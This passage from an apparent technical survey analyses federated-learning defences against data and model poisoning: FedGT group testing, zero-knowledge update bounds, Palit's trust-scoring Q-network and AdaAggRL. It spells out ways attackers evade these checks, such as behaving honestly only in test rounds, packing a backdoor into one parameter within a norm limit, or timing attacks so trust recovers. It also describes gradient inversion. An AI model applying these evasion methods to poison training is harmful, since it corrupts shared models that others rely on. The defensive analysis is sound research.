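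The server then tests each group's combined model on 100 clean examples. It records the model's accuracy or, for a targeted attack, how often the model recognises the attacked class. It also reduces the last layer's weights to one number, their projection onto the first principal component, which is the direction in which the groups differ most. It uses k-means to cluster the groups by both numbers, ideally with one cluster for each number of attackers in a group. The server labels the cluster with the highest average score clean and every other group contaminated. It always labels at least one group clean, so it is wrong whenever every group contains an attacker.

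The next step, decoding, turns these labels into a probability for each client. As in HiAudit-FL, the server scores every possible list of attackers against the test results, multiplying by 1 − p for each test that agrees with the list and by p for each that disagrees, where p is the error rate, which FedGT assumes is 5%. A positive test agrees with a list if the group contains at least one client on it, and a negative test agrees if the group contains none. The server multiplies each list's score by the list's prior probability, then adds up the results for all lists that include a given client. With 15 clients there are 32,768 lists, but an algorithm from coding theory computes the same probabilities without checking each one.

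The prior depends on the number of attackers, which the server estimates from the number of clean groups. If one of 15 clients is malicious, a group of four is clean with probability 11/15, so about six of the eight groups should be clean. With three attackers, about three groups should be clean, and with five, about one.

FedGT has two rules for excluding clients. FedGT-n̂m excludes as many clients as the estimated number of attackers, starting with the most suspicious. FedGT-Δ excludes every client whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets in advance to balance missed attackers against false alarms. Training then continues with the remaining clients.

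### Label-flipping experiments

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the data was IID and all 15 clients took part in every round. Up to five of them relabelled their pictures of horses as deer. The server ran the group test once, in the fifth of 30 rounds. Xhemrishi and colleagues compared FedGT with RFA, a robust aggregation rule that uses secure sums to approximate a geometric median but doesn't identify attackers. Attack success here is the percentage of horses that the model classified as deer:

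| Defence | Attack success, 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | Accuracy, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 17.6 | 38.4 | 78.1 |
| RFA | 5.4 | 11.1 | 25.2 | 79.7 |
| FedGT, count version | 4.8 | 4.3 | 18.6 | 79.5 |
| FedGT, threshold version | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 76.5 |
| Server knows the attackers | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 80.5 |

With five attackers, the threshold version almost eliminated the attack, but the model was less accurate than with no defence. The threshold version wrongly flags more honest clients in order to miss fewer attackers, so training loses those clients' data. The count version preserved more accuracy but was less effective against the attack.

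More accurate tests would not help much when attackers are common. Xhemrishi and colleagues calculated the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for the threshold version. This average was zero with one attacker, but with five it was 0.15 when 1% of group tests were wrong and 0.17 when 20% were wrong. The main difficulty is that too few groups contain no attackers, so the server has little evidence for clearing honest clients.

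A second experiment used ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs, with clients that differed in imaging equipment and mix of diagnoses. The attackers relabelled melanomas as harmless moles. With five attackers, the undefended model classified 38.7% of melanomas as moles. RFA barely changed this (38.5%), while the count version reduced it to 22.7% and the threshold version to 17.7%. The threshold version did better than a server given the attackers' identities (20.0%) because it also removed honest clients whose unusual data biased the model towards that mistake. But its average accuracy across all diagnoses fell to 54.9%, compared with 60.3% without a defence. About a fifth of the group tests were wrong, twice the rate on CIFAR-10.

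RFA sometimes did better than FedGT against untargeted attacks. When five clients shifted every CIFAR-10 label by one class, accuracy was 78.5% with RFA, 76.8% with FedGT's threshold version and 71.7% with its count version, compared with 49.1% without a defence. Because the honest clients' data was IID, the poisoned updates differed clearly from the honest ones, and RFA's median could suppress them without identifying the attackers. But RFA needs about three times the communication of ordinary secure aggregation in every round. Over 30 rounds, that equals about 90 rounds of ordinary secure aggregation, compared with about 32 for FedGT.

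The journal version, *FedGT* (2025), adds tests on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet parameters from 0.4 to 1.0. With three or five attackers, the threshold version had the lowest attack success of the defences compared, but the gap between it and a server that knew the attackers was wider than on IID data. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to their group test, which relies on honest clients behaving alike.

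Testing in every round helps much less with non-IID data than with IID data. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combined FedGT's evidence over 20 rounds, using different groups each time. With five label-shifting attackers among 15 clients, this raised the F1 score on IID CIFAR-10 data from 0.58 to 0.96, where 1 means the server excluded every attacker and nobody else. On non-IID data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.50. A simpler method scored 0.84 on the same non-IID data. It adds or subtracts points for each client according to how the client's groups perform compared with other groups, both within a round and between rounds.

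None of these experiments included a backdoor with a trigger, which would be harder for FedGT to find. Even if the backdoored groups formed their own cluster, the server could have trouble telling which cluster was clean, because it compares their accuracy on ordinary images, which a backdoor barely affects.

FedGT's attackers are also simple, in that they falsify their data but otherwise follow the protocol. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this the realistic threat among established institutions. An attacker that controlled its own updates could evade detection by training honestly in the one round with a test, or by sending a clean update to its test groups and a poisoned one to the main sum.

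### Group size and privacy

Smaller groups make attackers easier to find. If three of 15 clients are malicious, a random group of two contains no attackers 63% of the time, a group of four 36% and a group of eight only 8%. A larger group also dilutes a poisoned update, which makes the test less sensitive. Groups of one give the server every individual update, while a single group of 15 gives it no way to tell the clients apart.

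Group size doesn't fully determine privacy, because the server can add and subtract overlapping sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues measure privacy by the smallest number of clients whose combined updates the server can isolate this way. With eight groups of four, that number is four, so they describe the privacy as equal to that of secure aggregation with four clients. In a test with 30 clients in 12 groups of six, the number was six, and the threshold version still kept a targeted attack's success close to its level when the server knew the six attackers. Their proof covers only the group sums, so a later sum over the remaining clients could reveal more, as in the four-client example.

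A sum over four clients may also reveal something about their data. The 2025 version of *FedGT* cites evidence that combining more than one model effectively hinders data reconstruction. But *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies a malicious server training a language model, warns that sums over a few clients may still contain enough information for reconstruction.

Repeated testing adds to the risk. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes between rounds, so the server can combine sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same one. If it tested {1,2} and {1,3} in one round and {2,3} in the next, it could closely estimate client 1's model. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

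Decoding also limits FedGT to small federations. Each additional group doubles the number of cases the decoder must track, from 256 with 8 groups to 4,096 with 12. The 2025 paper therefore restricts the method to fewer than 50 clients and suggests approximate decoding for larger populations. *SMTFL* (2025) avoids decoding by scoring clients in groups of three and later moving the members of a suspicious group into different groups. An honest client in a suspicious group also gets a bad score, but it can recover after being moved.

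### Proving that an update is small

Another approach keeps the single sum over all clients and makes each client prove that its update is acceptable. Clients use zero-knowledge proofs, which let them show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *VFEFL* (2025) applies these proofs to encrypted updates. It requires that a client with a valid update can convince the server, that a client with an invalid one has a negligible chance of doing so, and that the server learns nothing about the update beyond its validity.

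In *RoFL* (2021), each client first sends a cryptographic commitment to its update, which hides the numbers but prevents the client from changing them later. The client then proves that the committed numbers are within a limit set by the server. For an L∞ bound, it proves that every parameter lies within a fixed range. For an L2 bound, which limits the update's overall length, it also commits to the square of each parameter, because these squares add up to the square of the length. The server can set the limit by training on public data and measuring the resulting update.

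With these proofs, the server doesn't have to trust clients to clip their own updates. An attacker that multiplies its update by 100 can't produce a valid proof, and the server can identify the client whose proof failed without seeing its update.

Later systems widened the range of checks and addressed the cost:

- *EIFFeL* (2021) supports arbitrary checks on updates. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per iteration.
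- Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, combined proofs of bounded inputs with a more efficient form of secure aggregation. Bell and colleagues report under 80 seconds of computation per client for updates with 250,000 parameters.
- *Armadillo* ensures that the server always obtains the sum of the valid updates, so that a client can't block training by sending an invalid one. It needs a constant number of exchanges between clients and server, whereas the robust version of ACORN needs more as the number of clients grows.
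- *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale their updates to a standard length and prove that the result is close to that length, allowing for rounding.

Large models still require a lot of computation. If ACORN's computation grew in proportion to model size, each client could need up to an hour per round for ResNet-18, the network of about 11 million parameters in FedGT's CIFAR-10 tests.

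A more basic limitation is that these proofs verify an update's size but not its purpose. Suppose a model has a million parameters, one of which responds only to the attacker's trigger, and the server limits the length of an update to 5. An honest client that spreads an update of that length evenly changes each parameter by 0.005. The attacker can put the entire change into the trigger parameter, and its proof is still valid because the update's length is 5. Averaging over 20 clients reduces the change to 5/20 = 0.25, which is still fifty times the honest client's 0.005. Ordinary images don't activate the trigger parameter, so accuracy doesn't change and honest training doesn't reverse the shift.

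Limiting every parameter change to 0.01 would reduce this shift to 0.0005 per round. But a real backdoor can work through many parameters at once, and the attacker can strengthen it in every round they join. A tighter limit slows the attacker further but also slows learning from honest clients, especially those whose unusual data requires large changes.

In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data, and each client proves that its own model is close to the reference and points in a similar direction. Like FLTrust, this defense depends on how well the server's data represents the clients' data. It also compares whole models, which differ little after one round of training, so the required similarity must be very close to 1 to constrain the direction of a single update. A backdoored model that stays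 within both limits would pass. EIFFeL could enforce a more specific check, but the server can't test for the backdoor directly without knowing the trigger.

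## The trust-aware deep Q-network: a learned policy on top of beliefs

A server that can see individual updates can learn how to weight clients instead of using a fixed formula. Palit trains a neural network, called a trust-aware deep Q-network, to adjust clients' weights from round to round, whereas the learned policy in *TrustFed* only picks clients to inspect. Palit's server computes three signals from each client's update and uses them to revise its belief about that client. The network then raises, lowers or holds the client's trust score, which sets the client's weight in the average.

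### From signals to trust scores

The signals cover direction (the cosine between the client's model and the shared one), size relative to the median, and effect on validation accuracy. The server combines them into an anomaly score A, but Palit doesn't give the weight of each signal in the score.

The cosine is a weak signal if the server computes it as the paper describes. Palit calls the client's contribution wᵢ an update, but his aggregation formula works only if wᵢ is a whole model, because averaging bare updates would discard the shared model. Whole models barely change direction in one round. Suppose a client's change is at right angles to the shared model and 5% as long. The cosine is then 0.9988, and it stays the same if the client reverses the change to sabotage training. The reversed change also has the same length, so only the validation test could detect it.

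That test helps little against the default attack, a backdoor. The attacker stamps a 4 × 4 trigger on a tenth of its training images, about three in each batch of 32, and relabels them as class 0.

The trust score changes by multiplication:

TS(i) ← TS(i) · (1 − λ·A(i) + η·C(i))

Here C is the quality of the client's contribution, which Palit doesn't define further. By default, the penalty λ is 0.3 and the reward η is 0.2. Suppose a fully trusted client has three bad rounds, each with an anomaly score of 0.8 and a contribution of 0.1. Each round multiplies its trust by 1 − 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.78, so three rounds cut it from 1 to 0.47. If the client then looks good, with an anomaly score of 0.1 and a contribution of 0.8, each round multiplies its trust by 1.13, and six such rounds bring it back to 0.99.

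An attacker could exploit this recovery by attacking in one round out of three and looking good in the other two. Each cycle would multiply its trust by 0.78 × 1.13 × 1.13 ≈ 0.996, and it would begin almost every attack with nearly full trust.

An honest client with unusual data can gradually lose trust, because trust falls whenever the contribution score is less than 1.5 times the anomaly score. If the client scores 0.4 for anomaly and 0.5 for contribution, each round multiplies its trust by 0.98. After 25 rounds, its trust would be 0.60, lower than the attacker's in the previous example. The formula can also push trust above 1, although Palit defines it as a number between 0 and 1, so the server must cap it.

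This formula uses neither the belief nor the network's action. Palit's pseudocode instead computes the trust score from both, using a function called TrustMap that he doesn't define. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to guess how much "increase" adds to the score and how the formula relates to TrustMap.

### Deep Q-learning

The network learns a function Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards the server can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. A server that knew Q exactly would simply pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates it from experience, using the fact that an action's value should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

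target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over the next actions a′

Suppose an action earns a reward of 0.5, the best next action has an estimated value of 2.0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.3. If the network's current estimate is 1.8, the error is 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the square of this error.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a neural network to estimate Q from the screen images of seven video games. The network beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. They stored the program's experiences and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Random sampling helps because consecutive experiences are too similar to make good training data, and storing experiences lets the network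 learn from each one more than once.

The program also had to explore, so it took a random action with probability ε and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of 10 million frames. Palit uses replay and the same kind of exploration. He calculates the targets with a second copy of the network, which he updates only every 100 steps so that the targets don't shift at every training step.

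A single game screen doesn't show everything that matters, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames. Palit's network receives the current signals and beliefs, and relies on the beliefs to summarise the past. It has no other record of what a client did earlier to fall back on if the beliefs are wrong.

The number of possible actions is also a problem. If the server chooses "increase", "reduce" or "hold" separately for each of five clients, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and ten clients give 59,049. Mnih and colleagues' network had one output per action and at most 18 actions. Palit describes a network with three outputs, one for each choice, but doesn't explain how they produce different choices for different clients. The server could run the network once per client, but his pseudocode feeds all the clients' signals into the network together.

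The reward, with its default weights, is

R = accuracy + correct penalties − 0.5 · wrong penalties − 0.5 · attack success

"Correct penalties" measures how well the server penalises malicious clients, and "wrong penalties" measures how often it lowers the trust of honest ones. Both require knowing which clients are malicious, so only a simulator can calculate this reward.

The published rewards don't fit the formula as Palit explains it. If all four quantities were shares between 0 and 1, the reward would lie between −1 and 2, but he reports an average of 8.45 in the first round. In an appendix, he describes the reward in terms of accuracy gains and the change in attack success. That would fit better, because a rise from 10% (random guessing) to the reported 18.5% is a gain of 8.5 percentage points.

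If the reward does count changes, it penalises a slowly growing backdoor only weakly. Between rounds 1 and 50 of the baseline run, accuracy rose by 44 points and attack success by 42. With weights of 1 and 0.5, and ignoring discounting, the server would gain 44 points for accuracy and lose only 21 for the backdoor. Most of the accuracy gain would come from clients' ordinary training, whatever the policy did.

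### Accuracy without detection

Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of them taking part in each of 50 rounds. A fifth of the clients were malicious in each round, and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. Each client trained a small three-layer network. He compared his deep Q-network with three other controllers: linear Q-learning, which replaces the neural network with a weighted sum of the inputs; policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly without estimating Q; and random actions. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds:

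| Controller | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5 ± 4.1 | 41.4 ± 7.7 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| Linear Q-learning | 16.0 ± 1.6 | 30.4 ± 25.0 | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
| Policy gradient | 15.9 ± 2.4 | 26.9 ± 27.3 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |
| Random | 16.3 ± 3.6 | 36.1 ± 30.0 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |

The deep Q-network is far more accurate than the others, and Palit concludes that it makes the best trade-off between robustness and accuracy. But its attack success rate is the highest of the four, and its ROC-AUC is close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. The other three models' attack success rates mean little, because a model near chance may give the same few answers for almost every image, and the measured rate then depends largely on whether class 0 is one of those answers. This could explain why those rates vary so much between runs.

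The backdoor also grew stronger as training went on. In the baseline experiment, which used the same settings with a different set of seeds, the averages were:

| Round | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0 | 20.4 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 18.7 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 56.8 | 26.1 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 58.0 | 38.6 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 62.3 | 42.9 | 0.50 |

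A model with 62% accuracy would misclassify about 4% of images from other classes as class 0 if its errors were spread evenly, so an attack success rate of 43% means the backdoor works. The rate might have risen further in a longer run.

The fall in ROC-AUC is less certain than the rise in attack success, because each round's figure is based on very few clients and its standard deviation is often around 0.2. But the eight values Palit reports from round 15 onwards average 0.49. Detection was best in the first rounds, before the server had much history, whereas it should have improved with time if evidence about clients were building up.

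Palit reports that beliefs about the clients separate early and then stabilise, and he takes this as a sign that the server can track which clients are reliable. Separation alone doesn't show that, because with detection at chance level, the clients rated as suspicious may well be honest.

### How much the policy contributes

In the default settings, ε falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over 5,000 steps. If the network makes one decision per round, a 50-round run has 50 steps, and ε is still 0.99 at the end. If each of the five participating clients counts as a step, the run has 250 steps and ε ends at 0.95. In either case, almost every action would be random, and the deep Q-network should have done about as well as the random controller.

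The other settings raise the same difficulty. The network trains on batches of 64 stored experiences, so one experience per round would not fill a batch in 50 rounds. With five per round, the first batch would fill in round 13, and the second copy of the network would update only twice in the run.

The network may have trained in earlier simulations. Palit's pseudocode takes a trained network as its input, and 20 runs at five steps per round would complete the exploration schedule. But he doesn't describe any earlier runs. He reports that the deep Q-network converged after 18 rounds on average, and that the schedule gives "several rounds of broad exploration" before the network mostly follows its own estimates. Such a short exploration phase would take hundreds of steps per round. If the network did train earlier, it also matters whether the other controllers trained as much.

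The 16% accuracy of the random controller is surprising too. Four out of five participating clients are honest on average, and an average with uneven weights should still learn from them. A likely cause is the formula for combining models:

w′ = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · TS(i) · wᵢ

This is federated averaging with each client's share multiplied by its trust score. Unlike FLTrust, it doesn't divide by the total trust, so the weights add up to less than 1 whenever any score is below 1. Suppose one parameter of the shared model is 1.0, every client returns it unchanged, and every trust score is 0.8. The new value is 0.8, and after ten such rounds it is 0.11. Local training works against this, but a model whose parameters keep shrinking towards zero loses what it has learned and may give nearly the same output for every image.

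If the simulation used this formula as printed, a controller that lowered trust scores would ruin the model whether or not it picked the right clients. In the appendix, Palit describes broad declines in trust under both linear Q-learning and the random controller, which would fit their low accuracy. He divides the final trust scores by their mean before plotting them, so the code may have done the same before averaging. If it did, the random controller's failure needs another explanation.

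The deep Q-network may have succeeded by barely changing the clients' trust scores. Palit gives two contradictory accounts of how it assigned trust. In the text, he writes that it separated clients early and sharply, while linear Q-learning lowered all their scores together. In the caption of the corresponding plot, he describes the deep Q-network's scores as relatively uniform and linear Q-learning's as clearly separated. If the caption is right, the learned policy was close to plain federated averaging, which would explain why accuracy was good, the backdoor still worked and detection was no better than chance.

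A run without any defence would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't compare the method with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLTrust, although Palit lists "substantially outperforming static robust aggregators and prior RL approaches" among his contributions. The experiments show only that the deep Q-network is more accurate than three other controllers of the same system.

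Krum would be a particularly useful comparison. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) found it reliable against backdoor attackers that take part in many rounds, as they do here, but not against a single round of exaggerated updates. The median and trimmed mean were ineffective against the many-round attacks because the malicious updates were too subtle. Krum's original condition on the number of attackers would also hold with one attacker among five participating clients, although it assumes IID data.

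Palit lists settings that include reversed updates, colluding attackers, and up to 100 clients, with up to half of them malicious. The published results cover only the backdoor attack, with ten clients, two of them malicious. He acknowledges that limited computing power restricted the experiments.

### Data skew and missing signals

In Palit's tests with different Dirichlet parameters, accuracy rose almost steadily as clients became more similar, but attack success was lowest at a parameter of 0.4, at 40.5%, and was back up to 51.6% at 0.8. Palit concludes that greater similarity consistently improves both measures, but most of the improvement came from moving away from the most skewed settings, where results also varied most. At 0.1, the standard deviation of attack success was 17 points.

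Since ROC-AUC hardly changed, the paper attributes the lower attack success to belief updates and the combination of several signals. But every setting used the same updates and signals, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between settings. Honest clients with similar data reinforce one another's training, which may make the backdoor harder to implant under any defence.

In another experiment, he withheld signals to imitate a server with a more limited view:

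| Signals available | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.3 ± 2.0 | 42.8 ± 5.9 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Direction and size | 62.4 ± 2.0 | 45.4 ± 5.2 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Direction only | 62.2 ± 2.2 | 47.0 ± 4.3 | 0.48 ± 0.01 |

The attack success rate rises by 4.1 points from the first row to the last. With five runs per row, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. All three rows used the same seeds, so comparing them run by run might give a clearer answer, but Palit reports only averages.

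The ROC-AUC of 0.55 with all three signals also seems to be an average that includes the better early rounds. The baseline run used the same settings and seeds, and its eleven reported values average 0.54, but the last is 0.50.

He interprets the stable accuracy as evidence that accumulated beliefs make up for weaker signals, but a policy that ignored the signals would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, he would need to test a version without beliefs, or one with the signals replaced by random numbers.

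### Attackers that change places

Palit reselects the malicious clients each round according to a "vulnerability score" that he doesn't define. His belief update doesn't account for these changes.

Clients may switch between honest and malicious behaviour even if their vulnerability scores stay the same. If the simulator samples five of the ten clients each round and makes the most vulnerable of them the attacker, the most vulnerable client overall attacks whenever it takes part. The second most vulnerable attacks in 56% of the rounds it takes part in, when the first is absent. The third attacks in 28% of its rounds, when the first two are both absent.

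If the assignment is random in each round, a client's history doesn't help the server tell whether it is malicious now. Each client has a 20% chance of attacking in every round, so the server should start each round with a belief of 0.2 that the client is malicious and update it using only the new signals. Carrying over beliefs from earlier rounds would penalise clients for attacks they are no longer making. FLDetector failed for the same reason in the tests by Gabrielli and colleagues.

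Palit's detection results are therefore hard to interpret. The signals may be too weak to reveal this backdoor, or the beliefs may have been tracking a set of malicious clients that kept changing. Keeping the same two clients malicious throughout a run would help distinguish these explanations.

### Simulated and real secure aggregation

All three signals depend on individual updates, which real secure aggregation hides. Palit ran his experiments in AIJack, a software library for simulating attacks and defences. The library provides secure aggregation through Paillier encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them (Takahashi, 2023). In the library's example code, the clients hold the decryption key.

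Paillier encryption would let a server apply trust scores but make them hard to compute. Multiplying the encrypted forms of 5 and 8 gives an encrypted 13, and raising the encrypted 5 to the third power gives an encrypted 15. The server could therefore multiply each encrypted model by a known trust score and add the results. But measuring a model's length requires squaring encrypted numbers, which Paillier encryption can't do. The server would also have trouble finding the median length, which requires comparing encrypted numbers, and performing the validation test, which requires running each client's model on images.

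*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the same conflict for many robust aggregation rules. The proofs in *RoFL* would reduce the size signal to a yes or no on whether each update is within the limit. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses cosine similarity to exclude suspicious clients and proves to outsiders that the server did so correctly. But the server can still read every update, and the paper leaves privacy from the server for later work.

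*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) comes closer to what Palit simulates. It uses two servers. One adds up updates that the clients have masked, and the other learns only each update's length and its cosine with a reference update, which comes from a small trusted dataset, as in FLTrust. Individual updates stay private if both servers follow the protocol and don't collude.

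To make the encrypted calculations affordable, Qin and colleagues first compress each update with a random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations of them. The projection roughly preserves distances. To keep the squared distance between two updates within a fraction e of its true value, with a probability of error of at most δ, the number of combinations k needs to be at least

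k = (4 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / e²

For an error of 10% and a δ of 1%, k is about 1,320, even if the original update has a million parameters. The cosine is then approximate, so an update at right angles to the reference, which should score 0, could score about 0.1 and get a little weight. The servers use the compressed updates only to calculate the weights, then average the full updates, so compression affects the shared model only through the weights.

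In the experiments, compression cut computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a factor of 17, compared with the same method uncompressed. The defence worked with up to 40% of clients malicious, with accuracy comparable to ordinary federated learning.

This design gives the server the direction and size of every hidden update, but not the update's effect on validation accuracy. This roughly matches the middle row of Palit's signal experiment, where ROC-AUC was 0.48. Direction should be more useful here than in his system, because the server compares each update with one from trusted data rather than with the whole shared model.

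## AdaAggRL and meta-Stackelberg learning: policies trained against simulated attackers

Only a simulator can calculate a reward like Palit's, so a server could train its policy in simulation, against attackers it controls, and then use the policy in real training. AdaAggRL and meta-Stackelberg learning both do this. Their main difficulty is that the simulated clients' data and the simulated attacks may differ from the real ones. To learn more about the real clients, both methods reconstruct private data from the clients' updates.

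### Estimating a client's data from its update

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaAggRL, a defense against untargeted model poisoning. An honest client trains on the same data throughout, so its updates should consistently reflect the same kind of data, while an attacker's made-up updates don't come from any such dataset.

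The server estimates each client's data by gradient inversion, a technique from research on breaking the privacy of federated learning. It starts with 16 blank images, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts their pixels until that gradient points in nearly the same direction as the client's. It does this by minimising

1 − cos(gradient from the images, client's gradient) + β · (roughness of the images)

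The roughness term, weighted by β, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures over random noise. The server stops after 30 steps, which is too early to produce recognisable pictures. According to Wang and colleagues, 30 steps are still enough to capture what kind of data the client holds.

To get the client's gradient, the server takes the difference between the shared model and the client's model and divides it by the learning rate. This is exact only if the client took a single training step, because an update from several steps combines gradients from several models.

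An image-recognition network then converts the reconstructed images into lists of features. The server compares two sets of features using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance d that is zero when their distributions match and grows as they differ. It converts this distance into a similarity:

S = 2 · cos(tanh(d/2)) − 1

A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.79, and a distance of 2 gives 0.45. The similarity stays above 0.08 however large the distance is.

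The server calculates four similarities for each client:

- **Reconstruction:** the cosine between the gradient from the reconstructed images and the client's own. A low value is a warning that the other three may be unreliable.
- **Current and history:** the client's data as estimated now and when it last took part.
- **Current and global:** the client's current data and the average over all clients in the round.
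- **History and global:** the client's earlier data and the same average.

In tests on handwritten digits under four attacks, honest clients' data stayed similar to their own history, while the attackers' similarity varied irregularly. On film reviews, attackers were generally less similar to their own history than honest clients were.

Like FLDetector, AdaAggRL compares each client with its own past, which helps honest clients with unusual data. It may also suit clients that take part only occasionally, because a client's data stays the same even as the shared model changes.

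However, an attacker can have a stable history too. Wang and colleagues found that under explicit boosting, an attack that exaggerates malicious updates, the reconstructed data could be wrong in the same way every round. Removing the two comparisons with the global average weakened the defence against this attack. A client that mislabels its images once and then trains as instructed might look just as stable, but the experiments didn't include this kind of data poisoning.

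### Five numbers per round

In each round, AdaAggRL's policy outputs five numbers. Four are weights that add up to one, and the server uses them to combine each client's similarities into a score. The fifth is a threshold b between 0 and 1. The server excludes every client whose score is at or below b times the highest score.

Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the list, and b is 0.7. (The example leaves out a rescaling step.) Three clients have these similarities:

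| Client | Four similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Honest, unusual data | 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Attacker | 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 |

The cut-off is 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60, so the server excludes only the attacker. If the weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the scores would be 0.82, 0.57 and 0.55, and the server would also exclude the unusual honest client. Wang and colleagues say the policy can learn to put less weight on the global comparisons when clients' data is strongly non-IID.

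The server also keeps a count for each client, which rises by one when the server excludes the client and falls by one, to a minimum of zero, when the server accepts it. The server divides an accepted client's weight by λ to the power of this count. If λ is 2, a client accepted after three exclusions in a row has a count of two and gets a quarter of its normal weight. But an attacker that the server excludes every second time gets no extra penalty, because its count is back to zero whenever the server accepts it.

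Like Palit's, AdaAggRL's published formula doesn't rescale the weights, so it would shrink the shared model's parameters. The method's high accuracy suggests its code does.

The policy learns through TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The reward each round is the drop in the clients' average loss since the previous round. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total drop in loss over the run, so an improvement that is later reversed adds nothing to the total.

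The server can't measure this loss in a real federation because it doesn't have the clients' data. Wang and colleagues say AdaAggRL has an advantage over FLTrust because it needs no root data, but they don't specify what data a real server would use in the simulator.

### AdaAggRL's results

The experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each of 500 rounds. Besides explicit boosting, Wang and colleagues tested inner product manipulation, which pushes the combined update against the honest gradient; local model poisoning, which optimises the malicious updates separately in each round; and an attack that plans its updates by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, was:

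| Defence | Explicit boosting | Inner product manipulation | Local model poisoning | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAggRL | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| FLTrust | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| Krum | 72.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 9.0 |
| Median with clipping | 70.9 | 73.6 | 60.5 | 11.5 |
| Median | 44.8 | 73.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Norm clipping | 10.0 | 65.9 | 13.9 | 8.5 |

Against the fixed attacks, at least one simple rule always came within three points of AdaAggRL, though not the same rule each time. AdaAggRL's advantage was much greater against the learned attack. On non-IID handwritten digits, it reached 95.6%, compared with 49.0% for the next best defence.

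The competitors' figures under the learned attack seem to come from very small tests. Across the five settings in the main results, 24 of these 25 figures are multiples of 1/200 or 1/32, as if each came from 200 or 32 images. AdaAggRL's figures don't follow this pattern. With 200 images, FLTrust's 64.5% on CIFAR-10 would have a standard error of 3.4 points, so AdaAggRL would probably still lead there in a larger test.

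The order of training also favoured the defence, because the attack was never trained against the final AdaAggRL policy. The attack first learned to beat other defences, and Wang and colleagues trained a temporary policy against it. The attack was then trained further against that temporary policy, and they trained the final policy against the improved attack. They suggest that future attackers could try to keep their reconstructed data stable while still doing damage. Such an attack would test the defence more directly.

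On the non-IID digits, AdaAggRL and FLTrust both withstood up to 90% malicious clients under local model poisoning and explicit boosting. A rule that only compares clients with one another can't do this. AdaAggRL probably succeeded because its reconstruction and history similarities don't depend on other clients, and because its policy had already learned in simulation what scores attackers tend to get.

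The extra computation was moderate. A round on CIFAR-10 took 7.2 seconds, compared with an average of 4.8 for the five other defences, although Krum took 8.7.

### A game with a hidden attack type

AdaAggRL trains against particular attacks, but the attack on a real server isn't known in advance. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this problem. Its server adjusts the strictness of its defence to suit the attack, without trying to identify the malicious clients.

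Meta-Stackelberg learning models the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which the server (the leader) commits to a defence, and the attacker (the follower) sees it and chooses the best attack against it. The server therefore has to judge each defence by how well it does against that attack. Suppose one defence scores 80 without an attack but 30 against the best attack on it, while another scores 70 and 55. The server should choose the second because it scores higher under attack.

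The server also can't see the attacker's type, which covers the attacker's aim (untargeted or backdoor), its method, and details such as the trigger. The server starts with only a probability for each type. The standard solution, a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, is the defence with the best average score when every type of attacker replies as well as it can.

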